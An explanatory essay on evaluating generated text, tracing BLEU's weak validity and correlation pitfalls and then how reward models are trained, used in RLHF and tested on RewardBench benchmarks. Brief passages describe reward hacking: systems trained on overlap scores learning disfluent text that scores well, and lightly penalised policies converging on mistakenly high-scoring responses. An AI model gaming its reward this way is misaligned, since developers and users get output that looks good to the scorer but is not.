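# What the history of evaluating generated text teaches about judging reward models

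## What are text metrics and reward models, and what would make either a good measure?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer from data, other text or a prompt. Examples include programs that turn a table of readings into a weather forecast, translation software, summarisers and chatbots. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) lists eight typical tasks, which differ in their input and output, such as a document and its summary, an image and its caption, or a conversation so far and the next reply.

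The same content can be worded well in many ways, so nobody can mark a generated text against a single correct answer. Researchers have instead relied on people who rate or compare texts, and on metrics, which are automatic procedures that score the quality of a text or a whole system. Developers of language models now depend on reward models, which are closely related to metrics. A reward model is trained, usually on human preferences, to score responses. Developers use its scores to train or steer a language model, which is called the policy in this setting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to raise a reward model's score.

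### One text, three scores

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) worked with restaurant descriptions in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*. One input gives the name as X, the area as X, the price range as moderate and the type as restaurant, with X standing in for proper names. The human-written reference text is "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X." Suppose a system produces "X is a restaurant in X with moderate prices."

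An overlap metric counts what the two texts share. Six of the system's nine words appear in the reference, and so do four of its eight pairs of neighbouring words, which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.50. BLEU, for years the standard metric in machine translation, combines counts of this kind. The system's sentence carries the same information as the reference, but it scores lower than "X is a cheaply priced restaurant in X", which gets the price wrong and scores 0.88 and 0.71.

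Novikova and colleagues collected human ratings by showing crowdworkers the record beside the outputs of two systems. The workers marked each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. Three workers marked every text, and the researchers used the median, so marks of 6, 6 and 5 would count as a 6.

A reward model doesn't need a reference. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which has no fixed scale, maximum or passing mark. For example, the public page of *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, an open reward model, shows two responses with scores of about 2.33 and 12.44. If the restaurant sentence scored 4.2, a developer could interpret that only by comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt.

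All of these are forms of intrinsic evaluation, which judges the text itself. Extrinsic evaluation measures what people achieve with a text, such as whether diners find a restaurant they can afford. It costs far more, so researchers often settle for what clinical medicine calls a surrogate endpoint, a cheaper measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. In medicine, for example, blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint for strokes.

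### Evaluation from 1990 to 2026

Evaluation practices have changed a good deal over one career. *NLG Evaluation: Past, Present, Future* (Reiter, 2026) reviews the field's conference at roughly ten-year intervals.

- **1990.** None of the 25 papers tested a hypothesis with numbers. Authors argued from linguistics or engineering, for instance that their grammar coped better with long-distance dependencies.
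- **2000.** Experiments had become important, but there was no standard kind. Some researchers used metrics, some used human ratings, and some measured how well people performed a task with the text.
- **2010.** Shared tasks, in which several teams attack one problem under common scoring, had become normal. The wider language-processing community expected BLEU in translation papers and ROUGE, another overlap metric, in summarisation papers. NLG researchers insisted on human ratings and could point to evidence that metrics were unreliable for their texts.
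- **2020.** Evaluation was now a research subject in its own right, and both of the conference's best papers were about it.
- **2026.** Generated text is often as good as the human reference or better, which undermines any score based on resemblance to the reference. Many researchers turn to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts. Others ask experts to annotate specific errors, run safety tests, or borrow randomised trials from medicine.

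Reiter adds that many users of LLM judges never check whether the judge works for their case. He expects qualitative work, safety evaluation and studies of real-world impact to matter much more by 2036.

### How a reward model learns

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that somebody judged better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected such comparisons for summaries of online posts and trained a model to predict which summary the human judge had picked.

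Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. Each response has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is e raised to a score r, the rule becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

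Developers usually build the scorer from a language model, adding a small layer that turns the model's last internal state into a single number. They then train the model and the layer together to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, and the higher loss produces a larger adjustment. Developers commonly make only one pass over the data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

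Only the difference between scores enters the formula. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Because the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant could also differ between prompts, so this training doesn't ensure that a text scoring 8 on one prompt is better than a text scoring 5 on another. The scores also don't show why judges disagree. If 73 judges in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether the other 27 were careless or wanted something different from an answer.

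### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The developer samples N responses, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the one that scored 0.7. A variant called rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring responses. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

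Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can drive the policy into repetition or nonsense, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = score − λ × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the starting model).

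The average of the bracket over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A response that has become four times as likely as it was at the start loses λ × 1.39. Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026.

The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. A one-point advantage in score therefore multiplies a response's odds against another by 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. When the penalty is light, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest, including any response that scores highest by mistake. Raising a proxy score past the point where true quality stops improving or starts to fall is called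 overoptimisation.

Developers also use scores to choose training pairs. They sample several responses to a prompt, label a high scorer "chosen" and a low scorer "rejected", and train the policy directly on these labels with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). According to Lambert, the scorer in most of the popular datasets is a frontier language model that rates other models' outputs. Any bias in the scorer, such as favouring longer responses, passes into the labels.

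### Two names for one job

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metrics and reward models do the same job. Both score the quality of generated text and are meant to match human judgment. He also complains that the two research communities ignore each other, and supports this with a citation count and two small experiments.

Metrics and reward models also overlap in their uses. Ito and colleagues found researchers using metrics to pick the best of several candidate outputs, to supply rewards for reinforcement learning and to filter training data. Reward models serve much the same purposes. Gehrmann recounts that in the second half of the 2010s, several groups trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems on overlap scores, and some of those systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019)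 then replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. That scorer, which is hard to classify as either a metric or a reward model, agreed better with people than ROUGE did and needed only the document and the summary.

Gehrmann grants that metrics and reward models differ in two main ways, one of which is breadth. A metric usually measures one quality of one kind of text, such as the accuracy of translations, whereas a reward model must score responses to nearly any request and account for whether the policy should have refused. The right time and way to refuse depend on the product and the company behind it, so Gehrmann doubts that a general benchmark can compare reward models at all.

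The second difference is that a policy trains against the reward model. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and concludes that the two fields should share methods but not substitute one tool for the other. This looks like a difference of degree, because research teams have always tuned systems to raise their metrics, and reinforcement learning does so far more persistently. One of the three systems compared by Novikova and colleagues learned directly from BLEU and ROUGE.

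### What would make a score a good measure

Text quality, like intelligence or teaching skill, cannot be observed directly. Social scientists call such a property a construct, and they have long checked the numbers used to measure it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought such checks to computer science, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applied them to LLM judges.

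Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching rarely changes that fast. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers claim it measures. Chehbouni and colleagues link poor reliability to random error and poor validity to systematic error. For example, a judge who always gives the longer text the higher mark is perfectly reliable, but the marks are not a valid measure of quality.

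Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds. The examples below apply their scheme to text.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A garbled summary should not come top. |
| Content | Does the score cover all relevant parts of the construct? | Word overlap treats a wrong price as one wrong word. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A metric's scores rise and fall with expert ratings. |
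| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | A helpfulness score should not climb merely because answers get longer. |
| Predictive | Does it forecast related outcomes that did not go into it? | The reward model with the higher test score produces the better policy. |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know about the construct? | Professionally edited texts outscore their first drafts. |
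| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Training on the score fills answers with padding. |

Researchers check convergent validity most often, because a correlation with human ratings is easy to compute. But such agreement can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a score for the risk of reoffending that treats arrests as crimes will agree well with other scores that do the same. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that early work on LLM judges relied mainly on agreement with human ratings, and that those ratings may not be valid.

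Predictive validity bears most directly on reward models. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from accuracy on held-out data. For example, some American hospital programmes for patients with complex needs selected people by predicting the cost of their care. Even accurate predictions of cost were a poor measure of need. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because they had not had equal access to care. Similarly, even if a reward model predicts unseen preference labels very well, that alone does not establish that a policy trained on its scores will be good.

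Testing an evaluation method is called meta-evaluation, and it usually means comparing the method's scores with human judgments, as an annual contest for machine-translation metrics has long done. At the system level, researchers check whether a metric's average scores rank translation systems in the same order as human judges do. At the item level, they check whether the metric gives a higher score to the better of two translations of the same sentence.

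A metric can be good at comparing systems but poor at judging individual texts. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* reports that ROUGE tracked human judgment across systems but could hardly identify the individual summaries that people liked. Averaging explains much of the gap, since independent random errors shrink about thirtyfold in a mean over a thousand texts. Best-of-N and the choice of training pairs don't benefit from this averaging, because each decision depends on a handful of scores for one prompt. Reinforcement learning combines many scores, which reduces some of the random error but doesn't remove a systematic error such as a bonus for length.

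## Why did BLEU turn out to be a poor guide to text quality?

Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 for developers of machine translation, who change their systems too often to wait for human judges each time. It was meant as a stand-in for those judges (the U stands for "understudy"), but researchers soon made it their main measure. In the 2006 paper *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translations based on BLEU scores, without showing a single translation.

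### How to compute BLEU

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. For each length from one word to four, it calculates the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference, a rule that researchers call clipping. If a reference contains the word "restaurant" once, the output "restaurant restaurant restaurant" gets 1 out of 3 for single words, instead of the 3 out of 3 it would get without clipping.

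If p₁ to p₄ are the four clipped shares, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, so one low share pulls down the whole score and a single zero makes it zero. The shares measure only how much of the output matches, so a system could raise them by writing very little. The brevity penalty, BP, is meant to prevent this. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. With several references, r is the reference length closest to c.

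Take the restaurant description again, with the eight-word reference "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X", and ignore the full stop.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is a cheaply priced restaurant in X | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| priced restaurant in X | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| X is a restaurant in X with moderate prices | 6/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

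BLEU ranks the description with the wrong price first and a meaningless fragment second. The only correct description scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

This is harsher than BLEU's normal use. Developers add up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without a four-word match doesn't reduce the score to zero. Papineni and colleagues also meant BLEU to work with several references, which give a good paraphrase more chances to match. Both practices reduce the problem, but BLEU still counts a wrong price as only one wrong word.

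### Different translations, same score

Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how many different texts can get the same BLEU score. Their example is a machine translation, 18 tokens long counting punctuation, about a man on his way to a plane for Miami. Ten of its 17 pairs of adjacent tokens appear in the reference translations. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that don't match leaves eight pieces. Every matching run of tokens lies within one piece, so reordering the pieces cannot break a match. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm", and all of them score at least as well as the original.

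A sentence of k tokens with b matching word pairs can be reordered in (k − b)! ways without lowering its BLEU score. For some sentences from one of the leading systems of 2005, that number was above 10^73. Words that match nothing in the reference translations can also be replaced without lowering the score. In the Miami sentence, "When" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" and the score would stay the same. Because every matched word counts equally, omitting a person's name lowers the score no more than omitting a "the".

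No real system shuffles its output like this, and fewer orders receive the same score as translations get closer to the reference. So the argument proves only that BLEU can go wrong. Callison-Burch and colleagues offered two cases as evidence that it did.

The first example came from a 2005 evaluation of seven Arabic-to-English translation entries by NIST, the American standards institute. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. In one sentence, it used "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference translation had "would boycott" and "meddling", and the two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. The system that came second on BLEU matched more single words in that sentence (27 against 24), but it got only 3 and 2 because it didn't convey that anyone was staying away from the conference. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the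 variation in the ratings for meaning (R² = 0.14). Without the entry that judges ranked first, it accounted for 87%.

That entry stood apart because English speakers had made it by picking among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. One could fairly object that a half-human entry can't test a metric meant for machine output.

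In the second case, which is harder to dismiss, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial program built from hand-written rules, with two statistical systems that they had trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. They gave one of the statistical systems only 1/64 of the training text so that its BLEU score would fall to just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. The reference translations came from the same proceedings as the training text, which may have helped the statistical systems match the references' wording.

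### Clear forecasts and accurate forecasts

A translator's source text already determines what to say, but many NLG programs have to choose their content, so a metric from machine translation may not measure that part of their task. Reiter and Belz tested BLEU and four other metrics on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009). They had several programs that did the same task by different methods, which was rare at the time.

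In their first experiment, all the programs worked from the same content and differed only in wording. Nine experienced forecast readers and 21 other people gave each text one mark from 0 to 5. Three meteorologists produced the references by editing the original human forecasts, which is probably why the originals scored 0.95 on BLEU, far above any program. But the expert readers ranked the originals third out of six. Across the five programs alone, BLEU correlated with the experts' marks at 0.70.

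In their second experiment, Reiter and Belz added programs that chose their own content, and the meteorologists wrote references directly from the weather data. Fourteen new expert readers also saw the data and rated the texts separately for clarity and accuracy on seven-point scales. BLEU's correlation was 0.58 with clarity and −0.28 with accuracy. When Reiter and Belz compared only texts with the same content, the correlation with clarity rose to 0.86, but none of the five metrics correlated significantly with accuracy in any version of the analysis.

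SumTime, the program that readers rated best on both scales, came fifth out of seven on BLEU. A simple template program came second for accuracy and last on BLEU. Part of the reason is that the three meteorologists who wrote the references described the same wind differently. For one October day, they opened their forecasts with "N-NW 12-17", "NW-NNW 12-15" and "W-NNW 12-16", so a program could be right and match none of them. More generally, Reiter and Belz argue that comparison with references shows how closely a text resembles what writers produce, while human ratings concern its effect on readers. Some forecast users had already found SumTime's texts better than the human ones.

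Seven data points are very few for a correlation, and Reiter and Belz concede that none of their results would pass a strict correction for the number of comparisons they made. An earlier study of computer-generated paraphrases by Stent and colleagues had found roughly the opposite, that metrics tracked meaning but not fluency. That study used only the original sentence as the reference for each paraphrase, so the metrics may have rewarded paraphrases that changed little. The weather study is therefore better evidence that BLEU is unreliable on content than that it is reliable on style.

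Novikova and colleagues, whose study supplied the restaurant example, also tested the metrics on three newer systems that had learned to write from data. The scores still agreed only weakly with the crowdworkers' ratings of the same outputs. The metrics were more reliable for comparing whole systems, and a very low score could help a developer find bad output.

### What 284 correlations showed

By 2018 there were enough studies of BLEU for Reiter to review them together in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*. He used a method from medicine, in which the reviewer sets the search terms and inclusion rules in advance instead of picking papers from memory. He searched titles in the main archive of language-processing papers and kept studies that reported a correlation between BLEU and a human evaluation over at least five systems or five texts. This gave him 284 correlations from 34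 papers.

Reiter again turned to medicine to decide how high a correlation should be. He treats BLEU as a surrogate endpoint for how useful or satisfying a text is, much as trials of AIDS drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood in place of how long or how well patients live. A surrogate is worth using only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the outcome. He based his cut-offs on those of a German institute that assesses medical treatments, which considers a surrogate only if reliable studies show a medium or high correlation. He counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low.

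BLEU's correlations with human judgments were mostly medium or high only when it was used to compare whole machine-translation systems. They were poor for individual translations, and in natural language generation they were poor for both systems and single texts. Five of the six correlations for other kinds of language systems were low. For reward models, the results on individual texts are the ones relevant to best-of-N sampling.

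Even the good result was unstable. Every year from 2007 to 2016, the organisers of the WMT translation contest reported how well BLEU agreed with human rankings of systems that translated news between English and German.

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
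| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The languages, the type of text and the kind of human judgment stayed the same for ten years, yet BLEU's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English. For English to German it was negative in 2009, meaning that systems with higher BLEU scores tended to rank lower with people. Only six of the 20 correlations are medium or higher. The organisers switched from rank correlations to Pearson correlations in 2014, which explains some of the variation but not the earlier swings. Reiter objects that a surrogate has to work where nobody has checked it, and someone who had validated BLEU in 2013 would have been badly wrong about English to German in 2014.

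He also found that the studies had validated BLEU against ratings and rankings, mostly from paid workers or the researchers themselves, and never against the effect of a deployed system on real users. Those ratings are themselves a proxy for usefulness, so agreement with them doesn't establish that BLEU predicts whether a system helps people. Only one paper compared system-level BLEU scores with people's performance on a task, and all its correlations were low or negative.

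Reiter's third worry was that BLEU might favour some technologies over others, as the Systran case suggests. He couldn't test this because many papers didn't report what kind of systems they had evaluated. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that this bias may explain the low correlations before 2013. Strong rule-based systems were in the contest then, and they tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 only a few remained, and human judges mostly ranked them below the statistical systems. BLEU had hardly changed since 2002. If this explanation is right, the correlations rose because the systems had become more alike, and a high correlation for one generation of systems is weak evidence that BLEU will be reliable for the next.

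Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU in machine translation to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", the original purpose described by Papineni and colleagues. The evidence did not support using BLEU outside translation, to judge single texts, or as the main evidence in a scientific paper.

### How one bad system can create a high correlation

Some of the high correlations were misleading. For example, four translation systems might have human ratings of 70, 72, 74 and 76 out of 100, and BLEU scores of 31, 30, 30 and 31 on the usual 100-point scale. The correlation is zero, so BLEU is no help in choosing among them. Adding a broken system with a human rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 15 raises the correlation to 0.99.

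The first four systems have not changed. A Pearson correlation multiplies each system's distance from the average rating by its distance from the average BLEU score, and adds up the products. Here the sum is 409, and the broken system accounts for 327 of it. The correlation of 0.99 shows that BLEU can tell a broken system from a working one, which people can do without a metric.

Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT contest, where human judges had rated translations from 0 to 100. To find outliers, they took each system's distance from the median human rating and divided it by 1.483 times the median of all those distances. They removed any system whose result was above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example above, the broken system gets −10.8 and the best one gets 1.3. The method uses medians instead of the mean and standard deviation because an extreme system distorts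 those.

| Languages and metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Finnish, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati to English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text and needs no reference, had a correlation of 0.92 with human judgment across 22 English to German systems. That would count as high on Reiter's scale, but it came entirely from two bad systems. Across the other 20, the metric had no relation to human judgment. Outliers don't always inflate the correlation. BLEU's correlation held up well without them for English to Finnish, and for Gujarati to English it improved when the outlier was removed, because most metrics had scored that system too high. Dropping the outlier there would hide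 a real error, so Mathur and colleagues advise researchers to look at a plot of the scores as well. Outliers can have the same effects on any test that correlates a scorer's ratings with people's across a few models, including tests of reward models.

The contest organisers had also noticed that, for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlations shrank towards zero or went negative as they narrowed the comparison to the four best systems. Mathur and colleagues doubted that this showed metrics fail on good translations. When they slid a window of four systems from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the correlations varied widely throughout, in places going from 1 to −1 when the window moved by one system, so four systems of similar quality are too few to support a conclusion either way.

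They got more reliable evidence by testing what a researcher wants to know, whether system A is better than system B, on 1,362 pairs of systems. Where the difference in BLEU was statistically significant but below 3 points, human judges found no significant difference for more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and gains of that size were real improvements about half the time. BLEU also missed real differences. People preferred one of the two systems in half of the pairs with no significant difference in BLEU.

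Three other metrics (chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM) made fewer errors, and Mathur and colleagues recommended them over BLEU. But reporting several metrics gives only limited protection, because over half of the wrong decisions each metric led to were shared by all five they tested.

### Why researchers kept using it

BLEU had advantages over evaluation by people. Reiter and Belz report that a trial of computer-written letters to smokers, which measured how many people quit, cost £75,000 and took 20 months. Ratings are cheaper, but an evaluation of SumTime by reader preference still took two months. Once the references exist, a BLEU score costs almost nothing, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same settings gets the same answer. Different ways of splitting text into words can change the score, so researchers eventually adopted a standard program, sacreBLEU, to keep results comparable.

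Some evidence did favour BLEU. *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*, an online guide to the translation literature, lists a 2003 study by Coughlin that supported BLEU across 124 evaluations, many of them for European languages. It also cites a 2010 study by Cer and colleagues, in which human judges rated systems tuned on BLEU reasonably well compared with systems tuned on newer metrics. Akiba and colleagues found in 2003 that BLEU correlated strongly with human judgement, but only among systems of a similar type.

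Even critics such as Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing similar systems. The reasoning is that if BLEU undervalues a certain style of translation, it does so equally for two systems that share the style, so the bias cancels out. Noise doesn't cancel out in this way. Similar systems usually differ by small amounts, and Mathur and colleagues found small differences in BLEU very uninformative. The pattern of errors was the same when they looked only at neural systems submitted by researchers. The argument therefore supports looking for a bug when a system's score falls by ten points, but not announcing an improvement in a paper because the score rose by one.

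The criticism has reduced BLEU's use only slowly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 NLG papers published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. They found that 81.5% of the machine translation papers reported BLEU. The share fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while COMET, a neural metric trained on human judgments, reached 39.0%. BLEU was also the most common automatic metric for dialogue systems, where a good reply may share no words with the reference.

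Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia". They count every paper that reports BLEU, even if only for comparison with older results, so their figure overstates how many researchers still rely on it. Their reading of 50 papers, to see whether researchers stated what each metric was supposed to measure, is more telling. For BLEU, researchers did so in 12% of cases, and their answers varied from coherence to relevance to how much of the content a text had kept.

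## How are reward models tested, and what do the scores mean?

The usual test of a reward model is quick and takes little compute. It uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, each with a better response labeled "chosen" and a worse one labeled "rejected". The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. A model that scored pairs at random would get 50%.

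Measuring a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses is an item-level test, because the result for each pair depends on the scores of two individual texts. Reiter's review found BLEU poor at scoring individual texts. How informative a high accuracy is depends on where the pairs came from and who decided which response was better.

### RewardBench fills up

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first public benchmark for reward models, RewardBench, in March 2024. The paper *RewardBench* describes pairs of answers with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for preferring one over the other, such as a bug or a false statement. The leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face list 2,985 pairs, most of them adapted from existing test sets, in four sections.

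| Section | Pairs | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answers by strong and weak models to AlpacaEval prompts; MT Bench answers with high and low marks |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT Bench answers with closer marks; LLMBar pairs, in which the worse answer often addresses a different question |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests, plus 250 harmless requests that a model should answer |
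| Reasoning | 1,431 | Human maths solutions against model errors; code in six programming languages |

The final score averaged the four sections, with some older test sets added at half weight because developers could train on their training data. Maths and code counted equally within Reasoning. One Chat pair therefore moved the final score about five and a half times as far as one code pair.

In some subsets, length was a clue to the correct answer. In the easy AlpacaEval pairs, the chosen text averaged 2,283 characters, including the prompt, and the rejected text averaged 646. For dangerous requests, the chosen text was shorter, averaging 597 characters against 1,828, because refusals are short. A reward model could do well on both by scoring long answers higher for ordinary questions and short answers higher for alarming ones. The leaderboard's notes identify the subsets with this problem.

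Starling-RM-34B was the top model when Ai2 announced *RewardBench*. By 2025 several models had passed 95%, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.8% for one of its models. The paper also compared 31 leading open models and found that a rise from about 80% to more than 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Translation systems also became more alike in the years when BLEU's correlations improved.

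Some of the rise also came from contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard, and a notice on Hugging Face warns that many of the top models were trained on AI-generated data that was contaminated by accident. The notice gives no estimate of how many points this added, so the high scores from that period are hard to interpret.

### RewardBench 2

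Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the earlier benchmark with *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts were unreleased questions that real users had put to chatbots. The team checked the prompts against twenty common language-model tests and found no overlap. Developers also use those tests on the finished policy, and if a reward model and a policy face the same questions, their scores may agree for that reason alone.

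Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets a point only if it scores the good one highest.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the bad responses | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements, some of them planted | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule, and people checked that following it hadn't spoiled the answer |
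| Math | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among models, then a person checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should refuse | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then a person checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | People wrote and checked the items |

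Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether the model rates every right answer above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0 passes both tests. One that gives red 9, green 5 and brown 4 gets the order right but fails the second test, because red is 4 points above green while green is only 1 point above brown.

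The checks differ in strength, and the one for Factuality produced an odd result. GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, around 30%. Claude had therefore picked the "right" response on every remaining item, yet it scored only 73.3% when tested as a judge on this domain. The judging prompts asked for the best response or a mark out of ten, not about accuracy alone. Either Claude was weighing other qualities or its judgments of accuracy were inconsistent. Two language models can also make the same factual error, and a wrong label then passes the check. Malik and colleagues checked only some of these labels by hand.

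Safety has a different weakness. As described, the good response is always the one that doesn't comply, so a reward model that simply scored refusals higher would do well. The older benchmark guarded against this by including 250 harmless requests.

They also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. They drew the benchmark's responses from 20 models because using only one family would give some reward models an advantage.

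### From pairs to fours

Suppose a reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 85% of the time. On RewardBench 2, it has to rank one good response above three bad ones. If its errors were independent, it would succeed about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). A random scorer would get 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, which leaves more room to distinguish weak models from random guessing.

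When a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, its errors in the three comparisons are related because the good response's score is used in all three. If that score is too low, the good response may lose all three at once. If the error in each response's score is separate and follows the same bell curve, a model that is right on 85% of pairs will be right on about 69% of sets of four.

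Prompts also differ in difficulty. If a model were always right on 70% of prompts and chose at random on the rest, it would score 85% on pairs (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 77.5% on sets of four (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25). In principle, a model that scores 85% on pairs could score anywhere from 55% to 85% on sets of four. It would score 55% if it never made two errors on the same prompt, and 85% if it always made three together.

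Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an open reward model, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. If it still won 95.1% of pairs, it would pick the best of four responses at least 85.3% of the time, even if each error fell on a different prompt. The change from pairs to fours can therefore explain at most about 10 of the 19 points it lost, and most of the rest presumably comes from harder or less familiar material. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 45.5% on the new benchmark for Starling-RM-34B, the original benchmark's first leader in 2024.

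Other benchmarks have adopted the stricter format. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports. On one measure, a model gets credit only if it scores the best report above all the others, and on another only if it gets the whole ranking right.

### The leading scores

The first row below comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Malik and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are general language models used as judges, and Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

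| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.5 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 67.8 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
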